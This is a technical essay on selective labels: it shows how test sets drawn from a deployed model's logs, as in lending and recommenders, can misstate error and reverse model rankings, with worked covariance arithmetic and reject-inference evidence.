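# Why test sets drawn from production logs can pick the wrong predictive model

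## How a deployed model shapes the data used to judge its successor

A predictive model estimates an outcome that is not yet known, such as whether a borrower will default, from facts such as the borrower's income and past debts. Organisations usually choose between two such models by running both on a test set of past cases that have known outcomes and were not used in training. If an earlier model helped decide which past cases have known outcomes, the test set is a skewed sample of the cases the new model will be used on, and the model that does better on the test set can do worse in use. Credit analysts call this sampling bias. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave it the name now common in machine learning, selective labels. The paper uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge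 releases the defendant.

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications in a year. Its deployed model gives each application a probability of default, and the lender approves the 6,000 with the lowest probabilities. Over the following months, it records whether each of those borrowers repays or defaults. The other 4,000 applicants never get a loan, so they have no outcome to record. The lender's analysts then train a possible replacement model on 4,800 randomly chosen records from the approved borrowers and keep the other 1,200 as a test set.

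*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends. The split protects against overfitting, because a model that has memorised oddities of the 4,800 training records gains nothing from them on the other 1,200. But a random fifth of the approved applicants is representative only of approved applicants. If S = 1 marks a case with a recorded outcome, and ℓ(f(X), Y) is the error of model f on a case with features X and outcome Y, then the test set estimates E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 1], the average error among borrowers. The lender wants E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average error over everyone who applies. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about bank lending.

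More records do not close the gap, because ten times as many borrowers would only make the estimate of the first quantity more precise. Records from elsewhere may not close it either. Medical statisticians distinguish internal validation, which uses data from the population that supplied the training cases, from external validation, which uses data from another place, period or setting (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). External validation is the more demanding test, but another bank's borrower records still include only people whom some bank approved.

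The *incumbent* is the model now in use, and a *challenger* is a candidate to replace it. The *logged test set* is the 1,200 held-back records. The *target population* is every case the chosen model will face, here all applicants, including the kind the lender now turns away. The *selection rule* determines which cases get a recorded outcome. It consists of the incumbent's score plus any business rule or loan officer's override. A case's *selection probability*, or propensity, is its chance of getting a recorded outcome under that rule. *Overlap* holds when every kind of case that matters has a selection probability above zero.

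Suppose the challenger would also approve 6,000 applicants, of whom 5,400 already have loans and 600 were among the rejected. The lender can check the 600 borrowers whom the challenger would drop, because it has their repayment histories, but it has no such histories for the 600 whom the challenger would add. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem as a graduate student consulting for a microlending company, where the incumbents were human loan officers. The company could use repayment data to check the new system's decisions to reject applicants the officers had approved, but it had no data on applicants whom the system would approve and the officers had rejected. It could therefore hardly weigh wider access to credit against its own solvency.

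### Why an outcome is missing

How much an analyst can correct for missing data depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, which *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies to lending.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if the lender approves applicants by lottery. Every applicant then has the same chance of approval, P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1), and the logged test set represents the full applicant pool. Lenders do not normally approve applicants this way, though a few do so in small experiments.

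Outcomes are *missing at random* if the lender follows its scorecard (the industry's term for such a model) without exception and keeps every feature the scorecard used. Selection then depends only on recorded features, so P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X). Among applicants with the same recorded features, approval is independent of repayment. This still holds if the scorecard changes from year to year, provided the lender has documented each version.

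Outcomes are *missing not at random* if something outside the file also affects who is approved and helps predict repayment. A loan officer might reject an applicant with a good score because of a County Court Judgment (a British court's order to pay a debt) that is not among the model's features. Approved borrowers are then more likely to repay than rejected applicants with the same features, and the difference can't be calculated from the file. D'Amour uses the word "intangibles" for what officers notice but nobody records. A lender can also create the problem later by deleting a feature that an old scorecard used, for instance to comply with a new privacy rule.

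A logged test set is unrepresentative even when outcomes are missing at random, as Kozodoi and colleagues stress. It may be possible to correct the result under this condition, but only if there is also overlap. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, assume both when they estimate a model's error on a target population: selection must depend only on observed features, and every feature profile must have a selection probability above some fixed positive number. A lender with a strict cut-off meets the first requirement but fails the second, because applicants who miss the cut-off have a selection probability of zero. Loan officers who approve a few of those applicants create some overlap, but their reasons are seldom recorded in the database, so the outcomes are then probably missing not at random.

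The lender can partly check overlap by looking for types of applicants who never received loans. It cannot tell from its own records whether outcomes are missing at random, because that would require repayment histories for people who never had a loan.

### Three ways an incumbent acts on the record

When a deployed lending model rejects an applicant, no loan is made, so no repayment outcome exists to record. Bail works the same way, since a defendant held in jail cannot fail to appear in court.

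In other settings, the deployed model decides which cases are shown or sent for labelling. Netflix has several pieces of artwork for each title, and its system picks one to show each member. The log records only the member's response to that picture. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the production system picks some pictures far more often than others, so a new model's measured performance is too low whenever it disagrees with the old one. Similarly, in medical testing, a model's score may lead a doctor to order a test. The score doesn't affect whether the patient has the disease, but the hospital learns the answer only for the patients it tests.

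These cases differ from a refused loan mostly in how much a company must risk to learn what another choice would have led to. Netflix risks little by showing a different picture, and for a small share of traffic it draws pictures at random from known probabilities and logs the exact probability of each draw. A lender that wants equivalent data has to lend money to people it expects to default.

Finally, the incumbent may change the outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give the example of a high-risk prediction that prompts early treatment and so helps to prevent the disease. The patient's record is complete and correctly states that the disease did not develop. However, a challenger that also rates the patient as high-risk will score worse on this case in the logged test set than one that wrongly rates the patient as low-risk.

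Valdrighi and colleagues write J(φ, θ) for the average error of model θ on the population that results once model φ is in use. Records collected while the incumbent is in use can at best give J(incumbent, challenger). The organisation needs J(challenger, challenger), which it could not get from those records even if it collected every missing label. Missing labels and changes in the population can also occur together. A lender doesn't see whether the applicants its model rejects would have repaid, and applicants may alter their finances, or their paperwork, to get approved.

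### The measures

Several standard measures appear in the evidence on this subject, and selection affects them differently.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a random positive case (a defaulter, say) a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would make the probabilities absurd but leave AUC unchanged. The Brier score does reflect such a distortion. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.2 gives a squared difference of 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults.

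Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags. A fraud team that investigates only flagged payments can calculate the model's precision but not its recall, because it doesn't know how many frauds the model missed.

Researchers often score ranked lists, such as recommendations, with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). The unnormalised version, DCG, adds up the rewards from the items in a list (clicks, for instance) and gives less weight to items further down, which fewer people see. Normalising divides this total by the highest total that any ordering could have achieved. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023) prove in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* that normalising can reverse the order of two recommenders even when DCG is an unbiased estimate of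 live reward. The choice of measure can therefore produce a wrong ranking even without selection effects in the data.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is the number of pairs of models that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, so if nine pairs are in the same order in both rankings, tau is 0.8. Tau can be this high even when the rankings differ on the order of the top two models, the only pair that matters to someone choosing a model to deploy.

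Researchers usually check a logged result against an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users or cases to different models and compares the outcomes. Each model then acts on a comparable group and produces its own data. Jeunen and colleagues note that engineers must bring the challenger up to production quality, that results take days or weeks, and that users suffer in the meantime if the challenger is poor. Netflix ran its artwork tests for at least four weeks. Lenders wait longer, since the microlender whose data Kozodoi and colleagues used counted a loan as bad only after three consecutive months of delinquency. These delays help explain why firms use logged test sets to decide which challengers to test live.

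### A wrong score and a wrong order

A test set drawn from production logs can misstate how well one model performs, and it can also rank two models in the wrong order. These errors are easy to confuse, but only a wrong ranking leads a firm to pick the wrong model.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that approved applicants by scorecard, learned the outcomes of those it approved, retrained the scorecard, and repeated this for 500 rounds. Testing the scorecard on previously accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of those it approved would default. Testing it on a sample of all applicants put the figure at about 21%. A lender that budgeted for the first figure would be in serious trouble, but it might still have chosen the right scorecard if the test had underestimated every candidate's default rate by about the same amount.

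There is good evidence that models can keep their ranking on a new dataset even when their scores change. According to the Max Planck essay, image classifiers rank much the same from one dataset to another, although their accuracies don't carry over. The ranking held even on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that researchers designed to differ as much as possible from the ImageNet benchmark in everything but size.

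It would be rash to extend that reassurance to production logs, because the deployed model's choices shape the test set, whereas none of the competing image classifiers had selected the test images. Challengers differ in how closely they resemble the deployed model, and the penalty for disagreement that Kong and colleagues describe is largest for the one that resembles it least. The error therefore does not cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Evidence from recommenders is mixed. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, compared rankings from sparse logs with rankings from dense user feedback and found that agreement varied with the dataset and with the feedback they treated as the truth.

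The ranking of two models flips when the one that does better on the recorded cases does worse on the unrecorded ones, by enough to outweigh its lead given how many unrecorded cases there are. Valdrighi and colleagues give a toy example, built to make a point about retraining, in which the ranking flips this way. Every applicant would repay. One in ten has a feature equal to +1, and the rest have −1. A model is a single weight on that feature, zero or more, and any incumbent with a positive weight approves only the +1 applicants. A challenger with weight 0 gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying, while one with weight 2 gives the +1 group 88% and the −1 group 12%. The measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Weight 2 has the lower loss on the lender's records, which contain only +1 applicants (0.13 against 0.69),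 but the higher loss over all applicants (1.93 against 0.69).

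## The arithmetic of a ranking reversal

In that toy example, the incumbent approved nobody with a feature of −1, but most incumbents approve at least a few cases of nearly every kind. Their approval rates vary widely across kinds, and those rates determine how much each kind counts in the logged test set. Survey statisticians have long had a formula for the error this causes in an average, and it applies equally well to the gap between two models.

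### The covariance formula

The *loss difference*, d, is model A's error on a case minus model B's. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, then d is 1 where only A is wrong, −1 where only B is wrong, and 0 everywhere else. E[d] is the average of d over the target population, and B is the better model if E[d] is positive. Let p be a case's selection probability, and let S = 1 again mark a case with a recorded outcome.

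An analyst working from the log gets the average of d over the recorded cases, which is their total d divided by their number:

E[d | S = 1] = E[S·d] / E[S]

A case enters the log with probability p, so on average it adds p·d to the top of this fraction and p to the bottom:

E[d | S = 1] = E[p·d] / E[p]

The covariance of p and d measures whether they tend to rise and fall together. Its definition is Cov(p, d) = E[p·d] − E[p]·E[d], so E[p·d] equals E[p]·E[d] + Cov(p, d). Dividing by E[p] gives

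E[d | S = 1] = E[d] + Cov(p, d) / E[p]

The last term is the error that selection introduces. It is zero if the lender approves by lottery, because p is then the same for everyone. The formula holds for all three kinds of missing data, as long as p is the chance of selection given everything about the case, including how it would turn out. It even holds without overlap, when p is zero for some applicants, but the lender then can't calculate the covariance from its records.

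Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces the algebra to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross. Survey researchers use a version with response probabilities, which Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit to Bethlehem. They add that the covariance is hard to estimate because nonrespondents gave no answers.

Suppose B is the better model. The log ranks A first if Cov(p, d) is negative and larger in magnitude than E[p]·E[d]. This happens when B's advantage lies mainly in cases the incumbent rarely let through. A weaker negative covariance shrinks B's lead without reversing the ranking. If the covariance is positive, the log overstates B's lead but still ranks B first.

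### A worked example

A lender has 1,000 applicants, 700 with long credit histories (the main segment) and 300 with short ones (the short-history segment). It approves 95% of the main segment and 10% of the short-history segment. Model A errs on 10% of the main segment and 40% of the short-history segment, while Model B errs on 12% and 25%. Within each segment, approval is unrelated to which model is right. The table gives expected numbers, so some are fractions.

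| | Applicants | Approved | A's errors, all | B's errors, all | A's errors, approved | B's errors, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main segment | 700 | 665 | 70 | 84 | 66.5 | 79.8 |
| Short histories | 300 | 30 | 120 | 75 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 695 | 190 | 159 | 78.5 | 87.3 |
| Error rate | | | 19.0% | 15.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

B is better by 3.1 percentage points over all applicants, yet A is better by 1.3 points in the log. People with short histories make up 30% of applicants but only about 4% of the log's records, so B's large advantage on them has little effect on its score in the log.

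The formula gives the same answer. The loss difference averages −0.02 in the main segment and +0.15 in the other.

- E[d] = 0.7 × (−0.02) + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.031
- E[p] = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695
- E[p·d] = 0.7 × 0.95 × (−0.02) + 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.15 = −0.0088
- Cov(p, d) = −0.0088 − 0.695 × 0.031 = −0.0303

The logged average is therefore 0.031 − 0.0303/0.695, or about −0.013, which is A's lead of 1.3 points.

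The log is accurate within each segment, and the overall figure misleads only because it mixes the segments in the wrong proportions. An analyst who split the log by segment would find B ahead among the 30 approved applicants with short histories, and could give those 30 more weight. If the lender approved more than about 30% of applicants with short histories, instead of 10%, the log would rank B first.

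### Which errors cancel

The log understates both models' error rates, A's by 7.7 points and B's by 3.3. This favors A by about 4.4 points, which is more than B's true lead of 3.1, so A ranks ahead of B in the log.

*The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) describes an example from a related problem, choosing proxy metrics, which are quick measures that stand in for slower ones. One method of estimating how well each candidate tracks the real goal had almost no bias when applied to a full archive of experiments, and it put 72% of pairs of candidates in the right order. A cruder method, with a bias of about −0.19, got 82% right. Its bias was largely the same for all candidates and so did little harm to the ranking, whereas the nearly unbiased method added more random error to each candidate's estimate separately.

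Missing outcomes also cancel wherever the two models make the same prediction. If both predict that a rejected applicant would default, they are both right or both wrong, and d is zero either way. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, use this to compare a proposed decision rule with an existing one. Putting limits on the difference in accuracy directly gives a narrower range than finding the best and worst possible accuracy of each rule and then subtracting. The subtraction method includes uncertainty about people whom both rules reject, although their outcomes can't change the difference. The gain disappears for precision, which already ignores people whom neither rule selects.

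The lender can use the same reasoning without knowing any of the missing outcomes, as long as it kept the rejected applicants' features. A made about nine fewer errors than B on the approved applicants. If A and B disagreed about only eight of the 305 rejected applicants, B could not have come out ahead, whatever those eight outcomes were. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) calls a set of labels that determines the winner in this way a certificate. The log in this example is not a certificate, because A and B must disagree about at least 40 of the rejected applicants to produce the given error rates.

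Even when two classifiers make the same prediction for every case, an unread label can determine which one scores higher. The same paper describes this problem for classifiers that act only on the cases they are most confident about, since the two may rank their confidence differently. A lender that approves a fixed number of top-ranked applicants has a similar problem, because its approvals depend on how each model orders them.

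### Why close contests are fragile

When one model is only slightly better than another, a small selection error can reverse their ranking. If B erred on 34% of applicants with short histories instead of 25%, its overall error rate would be 18.6%, against 19.0% for A, so B would still be the better model. But A would now score better on the log unless the lender approved at least 74% of that segment, compared with 30% before. Most refinements to a mature model offer gains of a fraction of a percentage point, so such close comparisons are common.

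Selection poses a greater risk to a ranking when two models disagree often and their advantages nearly offset each other. Two versions of a model that agree on nearly every applicant will also have similar error rates, but selection can do little to distort the comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI programming systems, points out that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks or from a trade in which each system solves a different subset. It recommends keeping the per-item differences to distinguish the two cases. For a lender, the trade is dangerous when one model does better on frequently approved applicants and the other on rarely approved ones.

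### Why more records do not help

Meng's identity separates the selection error into three factors. Applied to the loss difference, it reads

logged average of d − average of d over all cases = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of cases with a recorded outcome, σ is the standard deviation of d across all cases, and ρ is the correlation across all cases between d and being recorded, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The identity follows from the covariance formula if the probability p is replaced by S, which is 1 if the case's outcome was recorded and 0 if it wasn't. The covariance of S and d is ρ times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of S is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the √((1 − f)/f) in the identity. The identity is exact and assumes nothing about how the records came about.

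In the worked example, f is 0.695. If the models' errors are also independent of each other within each segment, σ is about 0.52 and ρ about −0.13. Multiplying the three factors gives −0.044, the 4.4 points found above. A correlation of −0.09 would have been enough to erase B's lead.

The number of records enters the identity only through the share f. If a lender receives a hundred times as many applications and approves the same proportion of each segment, it will have a hundred times as many records and the same 4.4-point error. The reported uncertainty does shrink. With 1,000 applicants, a typical 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −2.1 to 4.6 points, so a careful analyst would call the comparison undecided. With 10,000 it runs from 0.2 to 2.3, and with 100,000 from 0.9 to 1.6. The last interval looks conclusive even though A is actually 3.1 points behind.

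Meng expresses the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. For a large population this is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², or about 140 in the example, whether the lender has 70,000 records or 7 million. If the lender used a random sample of 140 applicants, all with known outcomes, it would pick the better model only about three times in four, but the wide confidence interval would show how uncertain the result was. With a very large log, it would pick the worse model almost every time, and the result would appear nearly certain.

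Much weaker correlations can do the same harm when the data cover only a small share of a population. From a large online survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The true margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, but the usual calculation would give 0.06. Meng also found that, on average, Trump's actual vote share lay further outside the survey's usual 95% interval in states with more voters. He named this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

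*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on the 2024 election, derives that in tight races the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size, if the sampled share and the correlation stay fixed. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) connects Meng's result to data that online systems collect passively, and concludes that collecting more data is a very inefficient way to make up for poor sampling. The log of a deployed model is data of this kind, with the added difficulty that one of the models being compared may have determined which cases were sampled.

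### Why a significance test misses the problem

To test whether two models differ, analysts usually calculate d for every test case, then divide its average by its standard error. The standard error estimates how much that average would vary across test sets drawn in the same way. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the underlying assumption for language models, that the test questions represent a larger imagined population of questions. For a production log, that population is the cases the incumbent would let through. Applicants with short histories would again make up about 4% of every new draw, so the draws would agree closely and the standard error would be small.

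The test therefore checks whether E[d | S = 1] is zero, but the lender needs to know whether E[d] is positive. Better technique doesn't fix this. Comparing models case by case gives a narrower interval than comparing two separate averages if the models tend to err on the same cases, but as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, it doesn't change the average difference. Bootstrapping estimates how results vary by repeatedly resampling the test set, which contains only approved applicants.

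No test of the log alone can determine ρ, because every recorded case has S = 1 and there is no variation in S to correlate with d. If a test could, the identity would give the exact error and hence the true average, which is impossible without some knowledge of the missing cases. Election researchers can calculate ρ once the votes are counted, and Meng suggests using values from past elections to judge how wrong a new poll might be. A lender can't do the same for the people it turned away, because it doesn't see how their loans would have turned out.

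### AUC compares pairs

The formulas above need an error for each case, which AUC doesn't provide. In *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data*, Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio (2026) write AUC as an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative case, where a correctly ordered pair counts 1 and a tie counts one half.

A pair of applicants enters the log only if both members do. If the lender decides on each applicant independently, the pair's selection probability is the product of the two individual ones. In the worked example, two applicants from the main segment both get loans about 90% of the time, a mixed pair 9.5% of the time, and two applicants with short histories only 1% of the time. So a model's skill at separating good risks from bad within the short-history segment barely affects logged AUC. The covariance formula still applies if d is the difference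 between the models on a pair and p is the probability of recording the whole pair. If approvals depend on one another, as when a lender has a fixed budget, multiplying the individual probabilities is not enough. *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment* (2026) therefore uses the joint probability of including both members.

AUC also depends on how varied the cases are. Ranking a very risky borrower above a very safe one is easier than ranking two middling borrowers, and approval removes many of the very risky ones. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated patients with a single risk factor. When they reduced the factor's spread by a quarter and left its effect on the outcome unchanged, a model's typical AUC fell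 from 0.92 to 0.88. Refitting the model to the narrower group did not restore the AUC, so the model's coefficients did not cause the drop.

Statisticians call this range restriction. It usually lowers the incumbent's AUC most, so it doesn't cancel out when models are compared. For example, suppose an incumbent sorts applicants into two equal-sized grades, where 10% of the first and 30% of the second would default. Its AUC over all applicants is 0.66. If the lender approves only the first grade, every borrower in the log has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the incumbent's AUC in the log is 0.5. A challenger with an AUC of 0.55 both in the log and over all applicants would look better than the incumbent in the log, even though it is worse over all applicants.

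Hand and Adams (2011), in *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, simulated two scorecards that were equally good on the full population, then tested both only on cases that scored above a cut-off on one of them. This removed all of that scorecard's low scores, but removed the other, new scorecard's low scores only to the extent that the two agreed. In a setting they thought close to real scorecards, the new scorecard appeared to lead by 0.129 in AUC when the correlation between the scores was 0.2, and by 0.034 when it was 0.8. A stricter cut-off widened the false lead. Applying an artificial cut-off to a UK bank's loan records also reversed the order of two scorecards.

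Selection can even raise a model's AUC above its true value. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated a classifier with an AUC of 0.830 on random cases. Its AUC fell to 0.719 when it was tested only on the half of cases it scored highest. It rose to 0.936 when the test cases were selected using a second classifier that was equally predictive but had unrelated scores. Together, the two classifiers accounted for nearly all the variation in risk, so once selection had narrowed the range of the second classifier's scores, the first explained most of the remaining variation. The AUC dropped to 0.683 when the scores used for selection were partly based on those of the classifier being tested.

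AUC calculated on approved borrowers therefore tends to favour the challenger, whereas Netflix's artwork logs favour the incumbent.

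## Lending, where rejected applicants have no repayment record

When a lender replaces its credit-scoring model, most applicants get the same decision as before. The change affects only the applicants on whom the two models disagree, called the swap set. The credit bureau Experian's guide *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) divides them into *swap-outs*, whom the old model approved and the new one would refuse, and *swap-ins*, whom the old model refused and the new one would approve.

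In the earlier example, the challenger had 600 swap-outs and 600 swap-ins. If 90 of the swap-outs defaulted, the challenger would reduce defaults only if fewer than 90 of the swap-ins would default, but the swap-ins have no repayment records. A lender that only wants to lend less doesn't need those records, because a challenger that approves nobody new has no swap-ins. But a lender that wants to grow, or to replace bad customers with good ones, gets all its new business from swap-ins.

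The group with no repayment record can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender, which led to 53,367 loans. About 181,000 of the applicants had credit scores below 660, and none of them got a loan. If a challenger model would approve someone with a score of 650, the log contains no comparable borrower. The recorded loan amounts are not quite comparable either, because the file on rejected applicants gives the amount they asked for, while the file on borrowers may give a smaller amount set by LendingClub's credit department.

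### Seven scorecards on two test sets

The most direct evidence of how this affects model choice comes from Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans. It granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, accepting the extra defaults, and so learned how people it would normally reject repay. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas et al., 2019) used these loans as a randomised sample alongside Kreditech's ordinary records of 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications. The default rate was 39% among the accepted borrowers and 66% in the randomised sample.

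They compared seven scorecards, all built with gradient boosting, a technique that combines many small decision trees. The scorecards differed in what their training data said about rejected applicants. One ignored them. The other six used *reject inference*, which means guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants and adding some or all of them to the training data:

- Labelling all as bad treats every rejected applicant as a defaulter.
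- Hard cutoff augmentation predicts each rejected applicant's risk with a model trained on accepted borrowers, and labels those above a threshold as defaulters.
- Parcelling groups rejected applicants by predicted risk and assigns labels at random within each group, at a default rate the analyst chooses.
- Voting keeps a label only if several models, trained on different parts of the data, agree on it.
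- Self-learning labels the applicants the model is surest about, retrains on them and repeats.
- Shallow self-learning, the paper's own method, uses a simpler model to assign the labels. Its best version also leaves out the rejected applicants who are most and least like accepted borrowers.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained each scorecard on three quarters of the accepted borrowers, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the randomised sample. They repeated this with each quarter held out in turn.

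| Training method | AUC, accepted borrowers | Rank | AUC, randomised sample | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow self-learning | 0.7362 | 1 | 0.8070 | 1 |
| Label all as bad | 0.7332 | 2 | 0.6797 | 7 |
| Regular self-learning | 0.7302 | 3 | 0.8063 | 2 |
| Ignore rejects | 0.7297 | 4 | 0.8007 | 4 |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.7295 | 5 | 0.7994 | 5 |
| Voting | 0.7293 | 6 | 0.7167 | 6 |
| Parcelling | 0.7277 | 7 | 0.8041 | 3 |

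Shallow self-learning performed best on both test sets, so a lender that relied on its log would have chosen correctly. If that method had not been a candidate, the lender would have chosen to label all rejects as bad, which was the worst option. Among the 30% of accepted borrowers whom that scorecard rated safest, 15.3% defaulted, compared with 15.6% for the scorecard that ignored rejects. In the randomised sample, the rates were 27.5% for the scorecard that labelled all rejects as bad and 20.6% for the one that ignored them, a difference of nearly 700 defaults per 10,000 loans.

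The likely reason is that many of the labels for people missing from the log, and only those labels, were wrong. In a later paper on the same data, Kozodoi and colleagues put the lender's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. If 39% of accepted borrowers and 66% of all applicants default, then between 16% and 27% of rejected applicants would have repaid. A model trained to treat them all as defaulters is largely learning to imitate the incumbent's refusals. That does little harm among accepted borrowers, and may even help, since a borrower who resembles the rejected applicants is probably riskier than average. But it makes the model bad at identifying which rejected applicants would repay, which it must do to find good swap-ins.

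Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.24, because 8 of the 21 pairs of scorecards change order. Each of these pairs includes either parcelling or labelling all as bad, so the other five scorecards come in the same order on both test sets.

### How far to trust the result

The fall of the label-all-as-bad scorecard is too large to be due to chance. An AUC of 0.80 measured on 1,967 loans has a standard error of about 0.01, and this scorecard's AUC was 0.12 lower than that of the scorecard that ignored rejects. Parcelling's rise from last to third is much less certain. Its AUC was 0.002 lower than that of the scorecard that ignored rejects on accepted borrowers and 0.003 higher on the randomised sample, so another draw of 1,967 applicants could easily have made it lower again. The 2019 paper reports significance tests in favour of shallow self-learning, but it appears to treat repeated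 resamples of the same 1,967 loans as separate evidence.

Kozodoi and colleagues also ranked 28 variants of self-learning, which differed only in their settings, by AUC on each test set. The correlation between the rankings was −0.0009. In a separate comparison of gradient-boosting models with different settings, it was 0.0132. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a lender could have done as well by choosing settings at random as by using its log.

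However, noise alone could produce a correlation near zero. The best regular and the best shallow self-learning scorecards differed by only 0.0007 on the randomised sample, so the differences between many of the 28 variants were probably too small to measure on that sample. Suppose the variants' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.002, and measurement adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.004 on the randomised sample and 0.001 on the accepted borrowers. Even if the true order were the same on both test sets, the measured correlation would be only about 0.4. With 28 variants, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.37 to 0.37.

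Some evidence suggests that the ranking on the randomised sample was not all noise. Kickout, an alternative measure the paper proposes that needs no outcomes for rejected applicants, had a correlation of 0.41 with that ranking. If there were no true relationship, a correlation that far from zero would turn up about 3% of the time, or more often if variants with similar settings behave alike. So AUC on accepted borrowers probably did miss something real. But failing to separate near-identical variants costs a lender little, and the result doesn't show whether the log can separate models that differ substantially.

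The randomised sample also fits poorly with the rest of the data. Kreditech's file implies an acceptance rate of 69%, and 39% of accepted borrowers defaulted. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the default rate across all applicants would be only 58%, yet it was 66% in the randomised sample. The file may contain only some of the rejected applications, since the historical acceptance rate was 20% to 40%. The randomised applicants may also have applied at a different time from the others, in which case some of the disagreement between the two test sets comes from changes in who was applying rather than from the incumbent's selection.

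In the later paper, Kozodoi and colleagues compared ten training methods. Labelling all rejects as bad came last again on the randomised sample, with an AUC of 0.668, against 0.798 for ignoring the rejects. This is not an independent replication, because they used the same 1,967 loans.

### Why AUC rose while defaults got worse

Five of the seven scorecards had a higher AUC on the randomised sample than on accepted borrowers, even though far more of the randomised applicants defaulted. The proportion of defaulters doesn't directly affect AUC, but range restriction does. Kreditech's incumbent model had already rejected the applicants who looked riskiest, and the randomised sample included these easy cases.

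The Brier score moved the other way, worsening from 0.183 on accepted borrowers to 0.209 on the randomised sample for the scorecard that ignored rejects. Predicting each sample's own default rate for everyone would have scored 0.238 and 0.224 respectively. The scorecard therefore ranked the randomised applicants well, but its probabilities were only slightly better than a constant guess. This might not matter to a lender that uses scores only to rank applicants, but one that sets interest rates or reserves from the probabilities would lose money.

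A lender can see a similar shift in AUC when it launches a new scorecard, because the scorecard changes who gets loans. *A statistical technique to enhance application scorecard monitoring*, in the *Journal of Credit Risk*, describes a scorecard whose Gini coefficient among accepted applicants was 36% during development and 48% after launch. The Gini coefficient is twice the AUC minus one, so the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.74. A version of the measure that accounts for the swap set was 45%, which suggests that most of the apparent improvement came from the change in borrowers.

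### A lender that accepted nearly everyone

The main evidence from another lender is older and less alarming. A British lender occasionally accepted almost every applicant to learn about the people it would normally refuse. Banasik and Crook (2007) explain in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* that the lender also recorded the decision it would normally have made. The data cover 12,208 applicants from 1997 and count a loan as bad if the lender passed the account to debt recovery within 12 months.

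Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003), in *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, found only a minimal gap in accuracy between a model trained on the applicants the lender would have accepted at its usual cut-off and one trained on all applicants. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, reported AUCs of 0.782 and 0.784 when they tested both models on all applicants. The lender would normally have accepted about two thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out bad, so the accepted group already included many bad borrowers.

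Crook and Banasik built an artificial incumbent scorecard to simulate a stricter lender. They fitted it to the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to score the 9,668 from England and Wales, and divided these applicants into five bands by score. The share who repaid was 89% in the top band and 45% in the bottom. The researchers could then treat only the top band as accepted, or the top two, and so on, while still knowing whether everyone else had repaid.

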